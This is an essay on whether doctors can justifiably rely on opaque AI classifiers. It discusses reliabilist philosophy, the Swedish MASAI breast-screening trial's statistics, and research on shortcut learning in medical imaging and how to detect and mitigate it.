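Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) question the comparison with aspirin in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, because aspirin always works in the same way, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. This objection doesn't apply to a classifier whose weights stay fixed between updates, but a new scanner or a different mix of patients can still change its error rate.

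Testing a diagnosis is also less direct than testing a painkiller. Patients can say whether their headaches have gone, but for many chest X-rays the reference standard has been a label that radiologists dispute. London's argument therefore works best where a biopsy or the later course of the disease settles who was ill.

### Reliabilism for algorithms

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply a version of Goldman's theory to medicine under the name "computational reliabilism". Durán and Nico Formanek had first worked it out for computer simulations. Durán and Jongsma imagine a program that calculates doses of chemotherapy. In their view, hospital staff can justifiably believe that a dose is right because the program is reliable, even though nobody can follow its calculations. Four kinds of evidence indicate reliability:

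- verification and validation, in which developers compare the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data;
- robustness analysis, which tests whether a result depends on the core of a model or is an artefact of its simplifications;
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses;
- the judgement of experts.

The formal definition is weak because it requires only that the next results of a reliable system be more likely to be trustworthy than results that an unreliable process gets right by luck. A dosing program that was wrong four times in ten might meet that requirement, even though no hospital would use it.

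Durán and Jongsma also argue that making the algorithm transparent wouldn't solve the problem. Engineers usually need a second program to show how a complicated one reached its answer, and users then have to trust that second program, which may be just as opaque. This is a fair warning about explanation software, but it fits poorly with the rest of their theory. If a good track record justifies trust in the classifier, it should also justify trust in the program that explains the classifier's answers.

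In a later chapter, Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, reorganises the indicators into three types:

| Type of indicator | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Accuracy, error rates, testing, care with data | Poor testing and cryptic error messages counted against the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses |
| Scientific practice | Experts' knowledge, and links to established theory | A drug-search program used known relations between diseases, genes and drugs |
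| Social assessment | Debate, replication, acceptance by other researchers | Doctors debated whether a drug the program had picked for COVID-19 was safe for patients with weak immune systems |

Durán's main example of why accuracy isn't enough is a network meant to recognise criminals from their faces. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained it on about 1,850 identity photographs, some of people convicted of crimes or wanted for them. It reached an area under the curve of 0.954. Durán reads this as about 95 per cent of faces classified correctly, although the area measures how well the network ranked criminals above non-criminals. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy dropped to 48 per cent, which suggests that it hadn't simply memorised the pictures. The network did well by technical standards, but crime depends on laws, policing and circumstances,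 and nothing known about these supports inferring criminality from a face. Durán concludes that the network's results did not justify Wu and Zhang in believing that anyone was a criminal.

The most developed form of reliabilism about algorithms doesn't treat a track record as sufficient. Durán writes that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record" but a tendency to give true results over a suitable range of cases, including cases that haven't come up yet. He considers good technical performance and scientific grounding each necessary but insufficient. A system with no medical theory built in can still qualify if researchers test its outputs afterwards, for instance in clinical trials.

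Durán admits he hasn't worked out how to weigh the indicators against each other. Two hospitals could therefore apply the same list to the same classifier and reach opposite conclusions.

### The Swedish screening trial

The strongest evidence that doctors can rely on an opaque system comes from breast screening in southern Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to screening supported by AI or to the usual method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how the AI-supported reading worked:

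1. A deep-learning program called Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. Its makers had set the scale so that about a tenth of examinations received each score.
2. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two radiologists read each one that scored 10. The second could see what the first had decided.
3. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots. Radiologists looked at the images without the marks first, and then with them.
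4. In the highest-scoring 1 per cent, radiologists had instructions to recall the woman for further tests unless the program had obviously raised a false alarm.

Readers could take difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists. The trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), leaves the recall decision to the readers.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) counts the cancers found at screening. The researchers then waited for interval cancers, those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number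 of interval cancers in each group.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

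Radiologists did 44 per cent less reading and, as far as the trial could tell, missed no more cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20 per cent more interval cancers in the AI group. The observed rate was 12 per cent lower, with a margin of error from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. That rules out an increase of more than 20 per cent but doesn't establish a decrease, although Lund University's headline was "Fewer missed cancer cases".

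The higher sensitivity has stronger statistical support but is harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers, which is 338 out of 420 for the AI group. The other group had only 355 known cancers. Because the trial randomly assigned the women to two groups of nearly equal size, both should have contained about the same number of cancers, so most of the 65 extra cancers probably had undetected counterparts in the other group. If that group also had 420 cancers, its readers found 62 per cent of them, not 73.8 per cent.

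Whether this makes the AI look better depends on how the extra cancers would have developed. Some would have turned up at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused trouble, so finding them led to needless treatment. Hernström and colleagues report 53 more invasive cancers in the AI group, mostly small, and 23 more that had not spread into the surrounding tissue, with about half of that increase in the most aggressive grade. This suggests that many were worth finding. But Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that neither deaths from breast cancer nor overdiagnosis was an endpoint of the trial.

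The trial tested a way of organising radiologists' work with a classifier, not the classifier alone. At least one radiologist was meant to read every examination, and no woman was cleared or recalled automatically because of a score. The specificity of 98.5 per cent is therefore a result for the radiologists and the program together, and a hospital that removed the radiologists couldn't assume it would get the same figure.

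Other trials have tested classifiers alone. Sánchez describes a study in which a program looked for diabetic eye disease in 900 people, with no specialist checking its answers. Its sensitivity was 87.2 per cent and its specificity 90.7 per cent.

### Right one time in four

Even the Swedish process, which did very well, gives positive results that are usually wrong. Suppose that 10,000 women attend screening and 60 of them have breast cancer. With a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 98.5 per cent, the results are roughly these:

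| | Recalled | Not recalled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| No cancer | 149 | 9,791 | 9,940 |
| Total | 197 | 9,803 | 10,000 |

Of the 197 women recalled, 48 (24 per cent) have cancer. False alarms outnumber true ones because so few of the women screened have cancer. The trial's figures were similar, with cancer in 30 per cent of the women recalled in the AI group and 26 per cent of those recalled in the other group. Cancer was somewhat more common among the Swedish women than in the example.

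This is a problem for a theory that judges whether a belief is justified by how often the process behind it produces true beliefs. Over all 10,000 women, the process is right 98.4 per cent of the time. A programme that told every woman she was healthy would be right 99.4 per cent of the time but would find no cancers. A medical process therefore has to be judged by more than how often it is right.

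A reliabilist can reply that the screening result justifies the belief that a recalled woman has about a one in four chance of having cancer, up from 6 in 1,000 before the mammogram. That is enough reason to examine her further. The result doesn't justify the belief that she has cancer, because such beliefs are false three times in four. This correction makes reliabilism defensible, but it also means that the track record doesn't support a diagnosis.

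The radiologists' contribution is also easier to see in these numbers. About 1,000 of the 10,000 women would get Transpara's top score of 10. Even if the program gave every cancer a 10, only 60 of those women, or 6 per cent, would have cancer if the hospital recalled them all on the score alone.

### Which track record applies

Every belief belongs to many classes, which can have different error rates. Goldman saw this difficulty himself, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman made it their main criticism in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). A score given to one woman in Malmö is an output of a deep-learning network, an output of Transpara, an output of Transpara version 1.7 on images from one make of machine, and an output for a woman in her forties with dense breasts. Reliabilists need to specify which of these classes determines whether the belief is justified. If the class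 shrinks until it contains only this woman's score, the process is either 100 per cent reliable or not reliable at all, and the theory is no longer useful.

Hospitals face this problem in practice. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* lists the trial's limits, which include a single country (Sweden), one AI system, one type of mammography machine and radiologists with moderate to high experience. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* used data from the Norwegian screening programme and found that a newer version of the software gave its top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1 per cent for the older one. There was almost no difference for interval cancers. A hospital that installs the new version has good reason to expect results similar to those of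 the Swedish trial, but its evidence comes from a slightly different process.

A system's performance can differ considerably from one place to another. Durán describes Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments and had been successful in American hospitals. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to the local doctors' choices. Durán calls such systems "locally" reliable.

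For probabilities of this kind, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach sensibly advised using the narrowest class for which good statistics exist. But narrow classes contain few cases. If a trial included 21 women with cancer from the group a doctor is interested in, and screening found 17 of them, the measured sensitivity would be 81 per cent, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 92 per cent.

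Hospitals trust radiologists, who also do better with some patients than with others, and defenders of track records can cite this in reply. But hospitals know a good deal about which cases are hard for radiologists. Dense breast tissue can hide a tumour, so researchers know to report results for dense breasts separately, as Gommers and colleagues did. With an opaque classifier, nobody may know which differences between patients or machines affect its answers. It could depend on something other than the disease and still have an excellent record wherever that factor stays the same. Some understanding of how the classifier works would help a hospital decide which records apply to its own patients, so reasons are useful even to someone who cares only about reliability.

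### Evidence that the process is reliable

The philosopher Keith Lehrer invented a character called Mr Truetemp to argue that a reliable process is not enough for knowledge. A surgeon secretly implants a device in Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and gives him accurate thoughts about it. Truetemp has no idea where these thoughts come from and never checks them against a thermometer. Lehrer argued in 1990 that Truetemp doesn't know the temperature, even though he is always right, because he has no information about whether his thoughts are trustworthy.

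Suppose a doctor accepts a classifier's output without knowing whether anybody has tested the classifier. Durán's definition implies that the doctor's belief is justified as long as the classifier is reliable, which seems wrong. Goldman's requirement for reasoning gives a better answer, at least if the doctor infers the diagnosis from the output. That inference starts from the belief that the output is trustworthy, and that belief needs its own justification. Test results can provide it, and they are reasons of a kind, although they concern the classifier and not the patient's lungs.

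In a commentary on Durán and Jongsma in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, Véliz and colleagues discuss how long such evidence lasts. They imagine a classifier that has learned to rate cancers as more serious in patients who live near a toxic factory. If the factory closes, the classifier may keep giving those ratings, and surgeons may remove tumours that would never have become dangerous. The patients would recover and nobody would notice a mistake. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials can reveal this sort of overtreatment. The Swedish trial partly supports them, since comparing its two groups revealed the 65 extra cancers but couldn't determine how many of them needed treatment.

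They also noticed a contradiction in the article by Durán and Jongsma, who present computational reliabilism as an alternative to transparency but also call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that a black-box algorithm is reliable.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, answer that their list of indicators was never meant to be complete. They are willing to add to it, for example with measurements of a system's uncertainty, which another commentator had suggested. They could also add repeated testing or randomised trials, so the factory isn't a decisive objection. But they don't resolve the contradiction, because they repeat that users don't need to open the algorithm and don't withdraw the sentence that calls transparency necessary.

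Durán and Jongsma also say that doctors should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and whether the input data are good enough. A pure track-record view wouldn't need this requirement. A doctor who makes these judgments is looking for reasons in the individual case, even if those reasons have nothing to do with the network's weights.

Both sides agree that a justified belief doesn't settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that reliably predicts a dangerous infection in premature babies. To be safe, some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups can accept the prediction. The algorithm's accuracy also doesn't settle what explanation a doctor owes the parents for that choice.

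### Whether the doctor knows

Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) make a stronger objection in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*. They consider a doctor who relies on an opaque system to predict the risk that a patient's breast cancer will return. The doctor has good evidence that the system is reliable, and its prediction is correct. They argue that the doctor still doesn't *know* the prediction is correct, because the doctor's belief is true partly by luck.

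Their argument depends on a condition that philosophers call safety, which says that a person knows something only if the belief couldn't easily have been false. Goldman had published a well-known example in 1976. A man drives through a district full of fake barns, which are only painted fronts, and happens to look at the one real barn. He believes correctly that it is a barn, but he would have believed the same of any of the fakes, so most philosophers deny that he knows. The argument about the doctor can be set out like this:

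1. AI systems sometimes malfunction.
2. Because this one is opaque, the doctor can't check whether its prediction for this patient is correct.
3. So much is at stake that the doctor can't simply ignore the possibility of a malfunction.
4. From the doctor's perspective, therefore, the belief could easily be false, despite the evidence that the system is reliable.
5. A person knows something only if the belief couldn't easily be false from that person's perspective.
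6. So the doctor doesn't know.

The first premise is true, but it applies to every instrument. A hospital laboratory's machine can also go wrong, and a doctor usually can't check a potassium level by looking at the patient. If the argument worked for the AI system, it would seem to show that doctors don't know the results of blood tests. Laboratories regularly run samples whose true values they already know, so they would soon notice a faulty machine. A hospital could test a classifier in the same way, using old scans with confirmed diagnoses. This would catch a general fault without making the system any less opaque. But it wouldn't catch a mistake that the classifier makes only on an unusual patient, and the second premise is persuasive in such cases.

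The second premise also depends on the task. A radiologist can look at a spot that Transpara has marked and order a biopsy, which may give an answer within days. Nobody can check a prediction that cancer will return within ten years until it returns or the ten years have passed. The argument is therefore much stronger for the case that Schmidt and colleagues chose than for most image classifiers used in diagnosis.

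Most reliabilists would reject the fifth premise. In the usual version, safety depends on what could easily have happened, regardless of what the person thinks or can rule out. The driver fails this test because there really are fake barns all around him. A doctor whose system is working normally and rarely fails faces no similar danger. Schmidt and colleagues make safety relative to the doctor's perspective, which brings back a demand for reasons that reliabilists never accepted. They have some justification, since the Mr Truetemp case shows that reliability without supporting information isn't enough. But their doctor does have supporting information, namely the evidence that the system works.

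It is also doubtful that the stakes affect what a doctor knows. It would be strange if a doctor knew what a scan showed when the treatment was a week's rest, but not when it was surgery. Some philosophers accept this consequence. It seems simpler to say that the doctor believes the same thing on the same evidence in both cases, but surgery requires more evidence than rest does. The third premise would then be about when to act, which is how Durán and Jongsma treat the matter.

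Even so, their conclusion may be right for another reason. Someone with one of ten million lottery tickets has excellent grounds for believing it will lose, yet most people would hesitate to say that they *know* this before the draw. The evidence is purely statistical and applies equally to the winning ticket. A classifier's track record similarly gives the same support to every output with the same score, including the wrong ones. In the screening example, 12 of the 9,803 women who aren't recalled have cancer, about one in 800, and nothing in the track record distinguishes them from the others.

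It is sensible to plan your finances as though your lottery ticket will lose, whether or not you know it will. A screening programme can send women home for the same sort of reason if the chance of a missed cancer is small enough and the programme will screen them again in two years. Radiologists also missed some cancers when two of them read every mammogram without software.

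## Correct verdicts that rest on the wrong features

A classifier can be highly accurate without detecting the disease it is meant to find. A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, happens when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain to let the air out, and the drain is easy to see on an X-ray. Suppose a hospital tests a classifier on X-rays of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a collapsed lung. Eighty of those 100 already have a drain, as do 9 of the other 900, for other reasons. A classifier that detected only drains would classify 971 of the 1,000 X-rays correctly.

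| | Drain | No drain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No collapsed lung | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| Total | 89 | 911 | 1,000 |

Now suppose the classifier detects only drains. It flags the 89 patients who have one and clears the other 911. Its accuracy is 97.1 per cent, its sensitivity 80 per cent and its specificity 99 per cent. But it misses all 20 patients with an untreated collapsed lung. They need the diagnosis most, because an untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless.

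The drain is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but is not what the label describes. The example simplifies a real case from *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019). A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a network that reproduced CheXNet and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain beside them, although 80 per cent of the collapsed lungs in the test images had one. The network's area under the curve was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

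A network that detected only drains would have scored about 0.5 on the untreated patients, the same as guessing. The real network did better, so it was not relying on drains alone. But anyone who saw only the 0.87 score would have overestimated how well it worked on these patients, who mattered most.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification, where a category contains unlabelled subgroups and the average hides poor results in some of them. It can happen even when the model uses no shortcut. A network for detecting hip fractures found 98.1 per cent of them overall but only 90.0 per cent of the subtle ones, which made up 6 per cent of the fractures and so barely affected the average. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem in newer models that take both images and text, whose performance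 drops sharply on particular findings.

### Equal scores from different features

Developers usually divide one collection of images at random, train on most of it and test on the rest. If 80 per cent of the collapsed lungs in the collection have drains, so will about 80 per cent in each part. Relying on drains will therefore work as well in the test as in training. More test images from the same hospital would only make the 97.1 per cent figure more precise.

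A second classifier ignores drains and responds to the lungs. It finds 80 of the 100 collapsed lungs, at the same rate with and without drains, and raises 9 false alarms, so its accuracy, sensitivity and specificity are identical to the drain detector's. But it finds 16 of the 20 untreated patients, while the drain detector finds none.

In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues named this problem underspecification. The training data and the test score together don't determine which of many possible models training will produce. In one experiment they trained several networks to grade diabetic eye disease, changing only the random numbers used in training. The networks did about equally well on ordinary test images, but their results varied much more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

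When two features lower the error equally well, training does not favour the medically relevant one. In detecting a collapsed lung, it may even favour the chest drain, because the tube is obvious while the edge of the lung can be a faint line.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Testing a classifier on images from other sources exposes some shortcuts. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 34.2 per cent were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with only 1.2 per cent from the NIH and 1.0 per cent from Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which hospitals use for patients too ill to be moved,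 and the criteria for labelling them as pneumonia were also looser.

A network trained on X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai had an area under the curve of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. When the NIH and Mount Sinai images were tested separately, the results were even lower, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

The combined score can be higher than both separate scores because the area depends on how often an X-ray with pneumonia outranks one without it. In the combined test set, roughly nine in ten X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and roughly eight in ten without it came from the NIH. A network that recognises the hospital can therefore rank most pairs correctly without detecting pneumonia. When Zech and colleagues ranked the X-rays by hospital alone, the area was 0.861.

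They also trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai. It used the metal letters that mark left and right, but most parts of the image were enough by themselves to identify the hospital, so cropping out the letters would not have solved the problem.

To test whether networks use such differences, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The sets had the same overall rate of pneumonia and differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

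| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | Area on the same two hospitals | Area in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The networks that performed best on X-rays from the two hospitals they were trained on did worst on X-rays from Indiana. Networks trained on a single hospital's images did about as well on the Indiana X-rays as on that hospital's own. When the two training hospitals had equal rates of pneumonia, the gap in performance nearly disappeared. This is stronger evidence that the networks relied on the wrong features than a drop in performance at a new hospital, which could have many causes. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia.

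The danger remains even when a classifier is used in only one hospital. Another network correctly identified whether each Mount Sinai test X-ray came from the wards or the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they went through the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a classifier could use the make of the machine as a shortcut within a single hospital too.

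### When the outside data share the shortcut

The COVID-19 networks in Oh and Jin's argument, which relied partly on the letters at the edge of the X-ray, come from *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020). DeGrave and colleagues built them the way other researchers had been building such systems. The 408 X-rays with COVID-19 came mostly from figures in scientific publications and from websites, while the 112,120 without it came from the NIH. Every difference between the two sources, in lettering, cropping or posture, was therefore also a difference between the X-rays with COVID-19 and those without it.

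The new hospitals where these networks lost half their performance were in the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained new networks on the Spanish data, expecting fewer shortcuts because both groups of patients came from the same region. These networks also did well on images from the Spanish data but badly on images from elsewhere, and simpler networks did no better.

DeGrave and colleagues also found that a good result on outside data can be misleading. Differences in how patients were positioned carried over from one collection to the other. In both collections, networks could also recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-rays had passed from front to back or back to front. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both, for example, a network could use sex as a shortcut and still do well on the outside data. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of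 their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease. They measured the half that was lost at the new hospitals, but they only estimated how much of the rest came from shared shortcuts.

Outside tests remain valuable, as Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) showed in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*. They compared two COVID-19 networks. One was trained on COVIDx, a public collection assembled from several sources, and the other on X-rays that a single health system, Henry Ford Health, had taken over the same months.

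| Training data | Area on its own test set | Area on three outside collections |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Henry Ford Health | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.79 |

Anyone choosing between them on their own test results would have picked the one that barely worked anywhere else.

### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

Researchers can test how much irrelevant information a collection of images contains by training a network on a label that the images can't show. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) did this with knee X-rays from a large American study of arthritis. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, their networks "predicted" with surprising accuracy whether patients avoided beer or refried beans.

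The networks probably detected differences between clinics and X-ray machines rather than any effect of beans on the knee. Those differences would have been related to diet because different kinds of people attended different clinics. The predictions were partly correct for the people in this collection, but a researcher who took them as evidence that diet affects the knee would have been wrong. If the label had been more plausible, such as a disease that nobody had thought was visible in the knee, researchers might have mistaken the same result for a discovery.

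Hill and colleagues had little success removing the irrelevant cues. When they prevented a network from using one, it would learn another that it had not used before.

### Traits that occur together in tumours

A shortcut can also be a real property of the disease. Doctors choose some cancer drugs according to biomarkers, such as a mutation in a particular gene, which laboratories normally identify with molecular tests. Researchers hope a network could predict a biomarker more cheaply from an ordinary microscope image of the tumour. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) argue that such networks often respond to something else that tends to occur with the biomarker.

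Mutations in the gene BRAF often occur in tumours that also have microsatellite instability, a build-up of errors in repetitive stretches of DNA. A network can learn to recognise the effects of the instability and report a BRAF mutation. It will tend to miss BRAF mutations in tumours without the instability, and to report them wrongly in tumours that have only the instability.

The study covered samples of breast, bowel, lung and womb cancer from more than 8,000 patients. Dawood and colleagues tested the networks within groups of similar tumours, such as those that all had the instability. Within such a group, the networks couldn't use the instability to tell which tumours had the mutation, and their accuracy fell substantially. According to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, the networks scored just over 80 per cent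 on some tasks. Predictions from the tumour's grade, which pathologists already assign from how abnormal the cells look, scored around 75 per cent.

The fall may have other causes. In Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer suggested that differences between the patient populations might explain it, or that each subgroup had too few training samples. Another asked whether the problem was specific to the two kinds of network that the study had trained. Dawood and colleagues replied by pointing to added analyses that used features from large pretrained models. They still think the networks could help decide which patients should have a molecular test first.

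Pretrained models can also pick up irrelevant differences between images. Laboratories stain and scan tissue slightly differently, so each one's slides have a characteristic look. PathoROB (2026), a benchmark for pretrained pathology models, uses images of 28 types of tissue from 34 medical centres. For each image, it finds the others that a model represents most similarly and checks whether they share its tissue type or only its medical centre. All 20 models tested grouped images by centre to some extent, some much more than others. If a hospital builds a classifier on one of these models, and most of the training examples of a certain tumour came from one centre, the classifier can learn to identify the tumour by that centre's characteristic look, which the model already represents.

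### Cues that are unused or legitimate

A network doesn't necessarily use every cue it could use. Networks can recognise a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray, but that alone doesn't show that a pneumonia classifier uses race. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts in classifiers built on MedCLIP, a model pretrained on X-rays and reports. For enlarged hearts, they compared images from two manufacturers' machines and found no clear sign that the classifier relied on the machine. For collapsed lungs, the area under the curve was only slightly higher for images with chest drains (0.840) than for those without (0.812), although other measurements suggested some reliance on drains.

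The most obvious explanation for a classifier's bias may also be wrong. Earlier studies had found that classifiers detect collapsed lungs better in one sex than in the other, which could suggest that they respond to anatomy. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) points out that the proportion of patients with chest drains also differed between men and women. When its test images were balanced for drains, the gap between the sexes was no longer statistically significant. Trying to fix the classifier by hiding the patient's sex would therefore have targeted the wrong feature.

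Some correlated cues are good evidence. MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught the infection in hospital, because that changes which bacteria are likely. The use of a portable X-ray machine likewise suggests that a patient is very ill, which doctors reasonably consider when judging whether pneumonia is likely. Zech and colleagues note that a model relying on such features might work well in new hospitals, since many hospitals use portable machines in the same way.

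But a doctor who doesn't know about the cue can easily count it twice. Suppose 10 per cent of a hospital's X-rays show pneumonia, but on one ward the figure is 40 per cent. The classifier detects only the ward's machine and outputs 0.40, which is perfectly calibrated. Compared with the hospital average, this raises the odds of pneumonia sixfold, from 1:9 to 6:9. The doctor already knows which ward the patient is on and so starts from 40 per cent. If the doctor treats the score as new evidence and raises the odds sixfold again, the result is 80 per cent. MYCIN reduced this danger to some extent because the doctor could see that a rule had used information about the hospital.

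A cue can also be good evidence for a different question from the one being asked. A drain is strong evidence that a doctor has already made a diagnosis. In the example, 20 of the 911 patients without a drain (2.2 per cent) have a collapsed lung, and the classifier clears all 911. Their risk is 2.2 per cent both before and after the verdict, so an emergency doctor learns nothing from it.

### Testing what a classifier uses

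The most direct test is to change only the cue. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters between X-rays with and without COVID-19, and the networks' estimates moved towards the diagnosis that usually went with the new letter. Because pasting anything into an image might affect a network's output, they also swapped randomly chosen patches of the same size, which had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the picture, where they appeared more often in the COVID-19 images, also raised the estimated odds of the disease.

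Researchers can check a method for finding shortcuts by planting one. *Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis* did this by adding the word "PNEUMONIA" to the top-left corner of every abnormal X-ray. The method altered normal X-rays until the network classified them as abnormal, and it changed only that corner. Heat maps are another way to look for such cues, but they have problems too.

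Some cues can't be cut out of an image, because they are spread through all of it or overlap with the disease. Stratified testing leaves the image intact and compares results for patients with and without the cue. It would expose the drain detector, which would find none of the 20 collapsed lungs in patients without drains. But the method needs reliable records of which patients have the cue. Pedersen and colleagues used software to label drains on the X-rays without a collapsed lung. When they looked at five of these images themselves, three had a drain that the software had missed.

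Zhang and colleagues tested the data before training any diagnostic network. They randomly divided nearly 47,000 normal chest X-rays into two groups and altered the sharpness of one. Because the split was random and all the X-rays were normal, a network trained to tell the groups apart could only have learned about sharpness. They then ran it on collections of COVID-19 X-rays. If it could separate patients with COVID-19 from the others, the two sets of X-rays must have differed in sharpness. On COVIDx, the network achieved an area under the ROC curve of 0.84, and a similar network for contrast reached 0.81. On three collections compiled by medical professionals, the results were close to 0.5, which is chance level. This method shows whether a shortcut is available, but a separate test is needed to show that a diagnostic network uses it.

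All of these methods work best when somebody already suspects a particular cue. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that dividing test results by age, sex or other recorded facts can't reveal a problem linked to something in the image that nobody recorded. Software can help by grouping images that a network represents similarly. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped images of collapsed lungs this way, 84 per cent of those in the group with few errors had drains, compared with 17 per cent in the group with many. The technique was much less useful on a collection of bone and joint X-rays, and a person still has to work out what the images in a group have in common.

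*Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, a review of work published up to 2024, found that most machine-learning studies of medical images neither test for shortcuts nor report on them. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was responding to the questioner's posture.

### Removing a shortcut

Methods for reducing reliance on a known shortcut now work fairly well. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs. They chose the training images so that, in 95 per cent of them, patients with fluid were of one sex and patients without it were of the other. They tested the networks on images where sex and diagnosis were unrelated, and on images where the pattern was reversed.

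| Method | Area, sex and diagnosis unrelated | Area, pattern reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Showing the rare combinations more often | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Training the network to discard information about sex | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Penalising overlap between features for sex and for disease | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Showing rare combinations and penalising overlap | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Without correction, the network did worse than guessing when the pattern was reversed. The simplest remedy, showing the network the rare combinations more often, worked almost as well as the best combination of methods. Afterwards, Müller and Berens could still recover the patient's sex for 67 per cent of the images from the internal values the network used for its diagnosis, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. This suggests that a network can contain information about a cue without depending on it much.

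Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, correct the scores after training. They argue that a network exposed to a shortcut learns a different starting probability for each group. Suppose three-quarters of the training X-rays with drains show a collapsed lung, but only a quarter of those without drains do. If the lungs are uninformative, a calibrated network will output 0.75 for a patient with a drain and 0.25 for one without. Dividing the odds by three for patients with drains and multiplying them by three for patients without gives both groups the same starting probability. A score of 0.70 with a drain then becomes 0.44, while 0.60 without a drain becomes 0.82, which reverses the order of the two patients. Kina and Petersen fit this kind of correction to the data separately for each group.

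They tested it on X-rays where relying on the drain led to the right answer and on X-rays where it led to the wrong one. Before the correction, a network of CheXNet's design had an area of 0.995 on the first kind and 0.23 on the second. Afterwards, it had 0.73 on both. The fall from 0.995 is a smaller loss than it looks, since most of that score came from the drains. The result also suggests that the network had learned something about collapsed lungs that barely showed in its original scores. Large pretrained models depended less on drains to begin with. After the correction, two of them scored higher where the drain was misleading than where it was helpful, so the correction may have gone too far.

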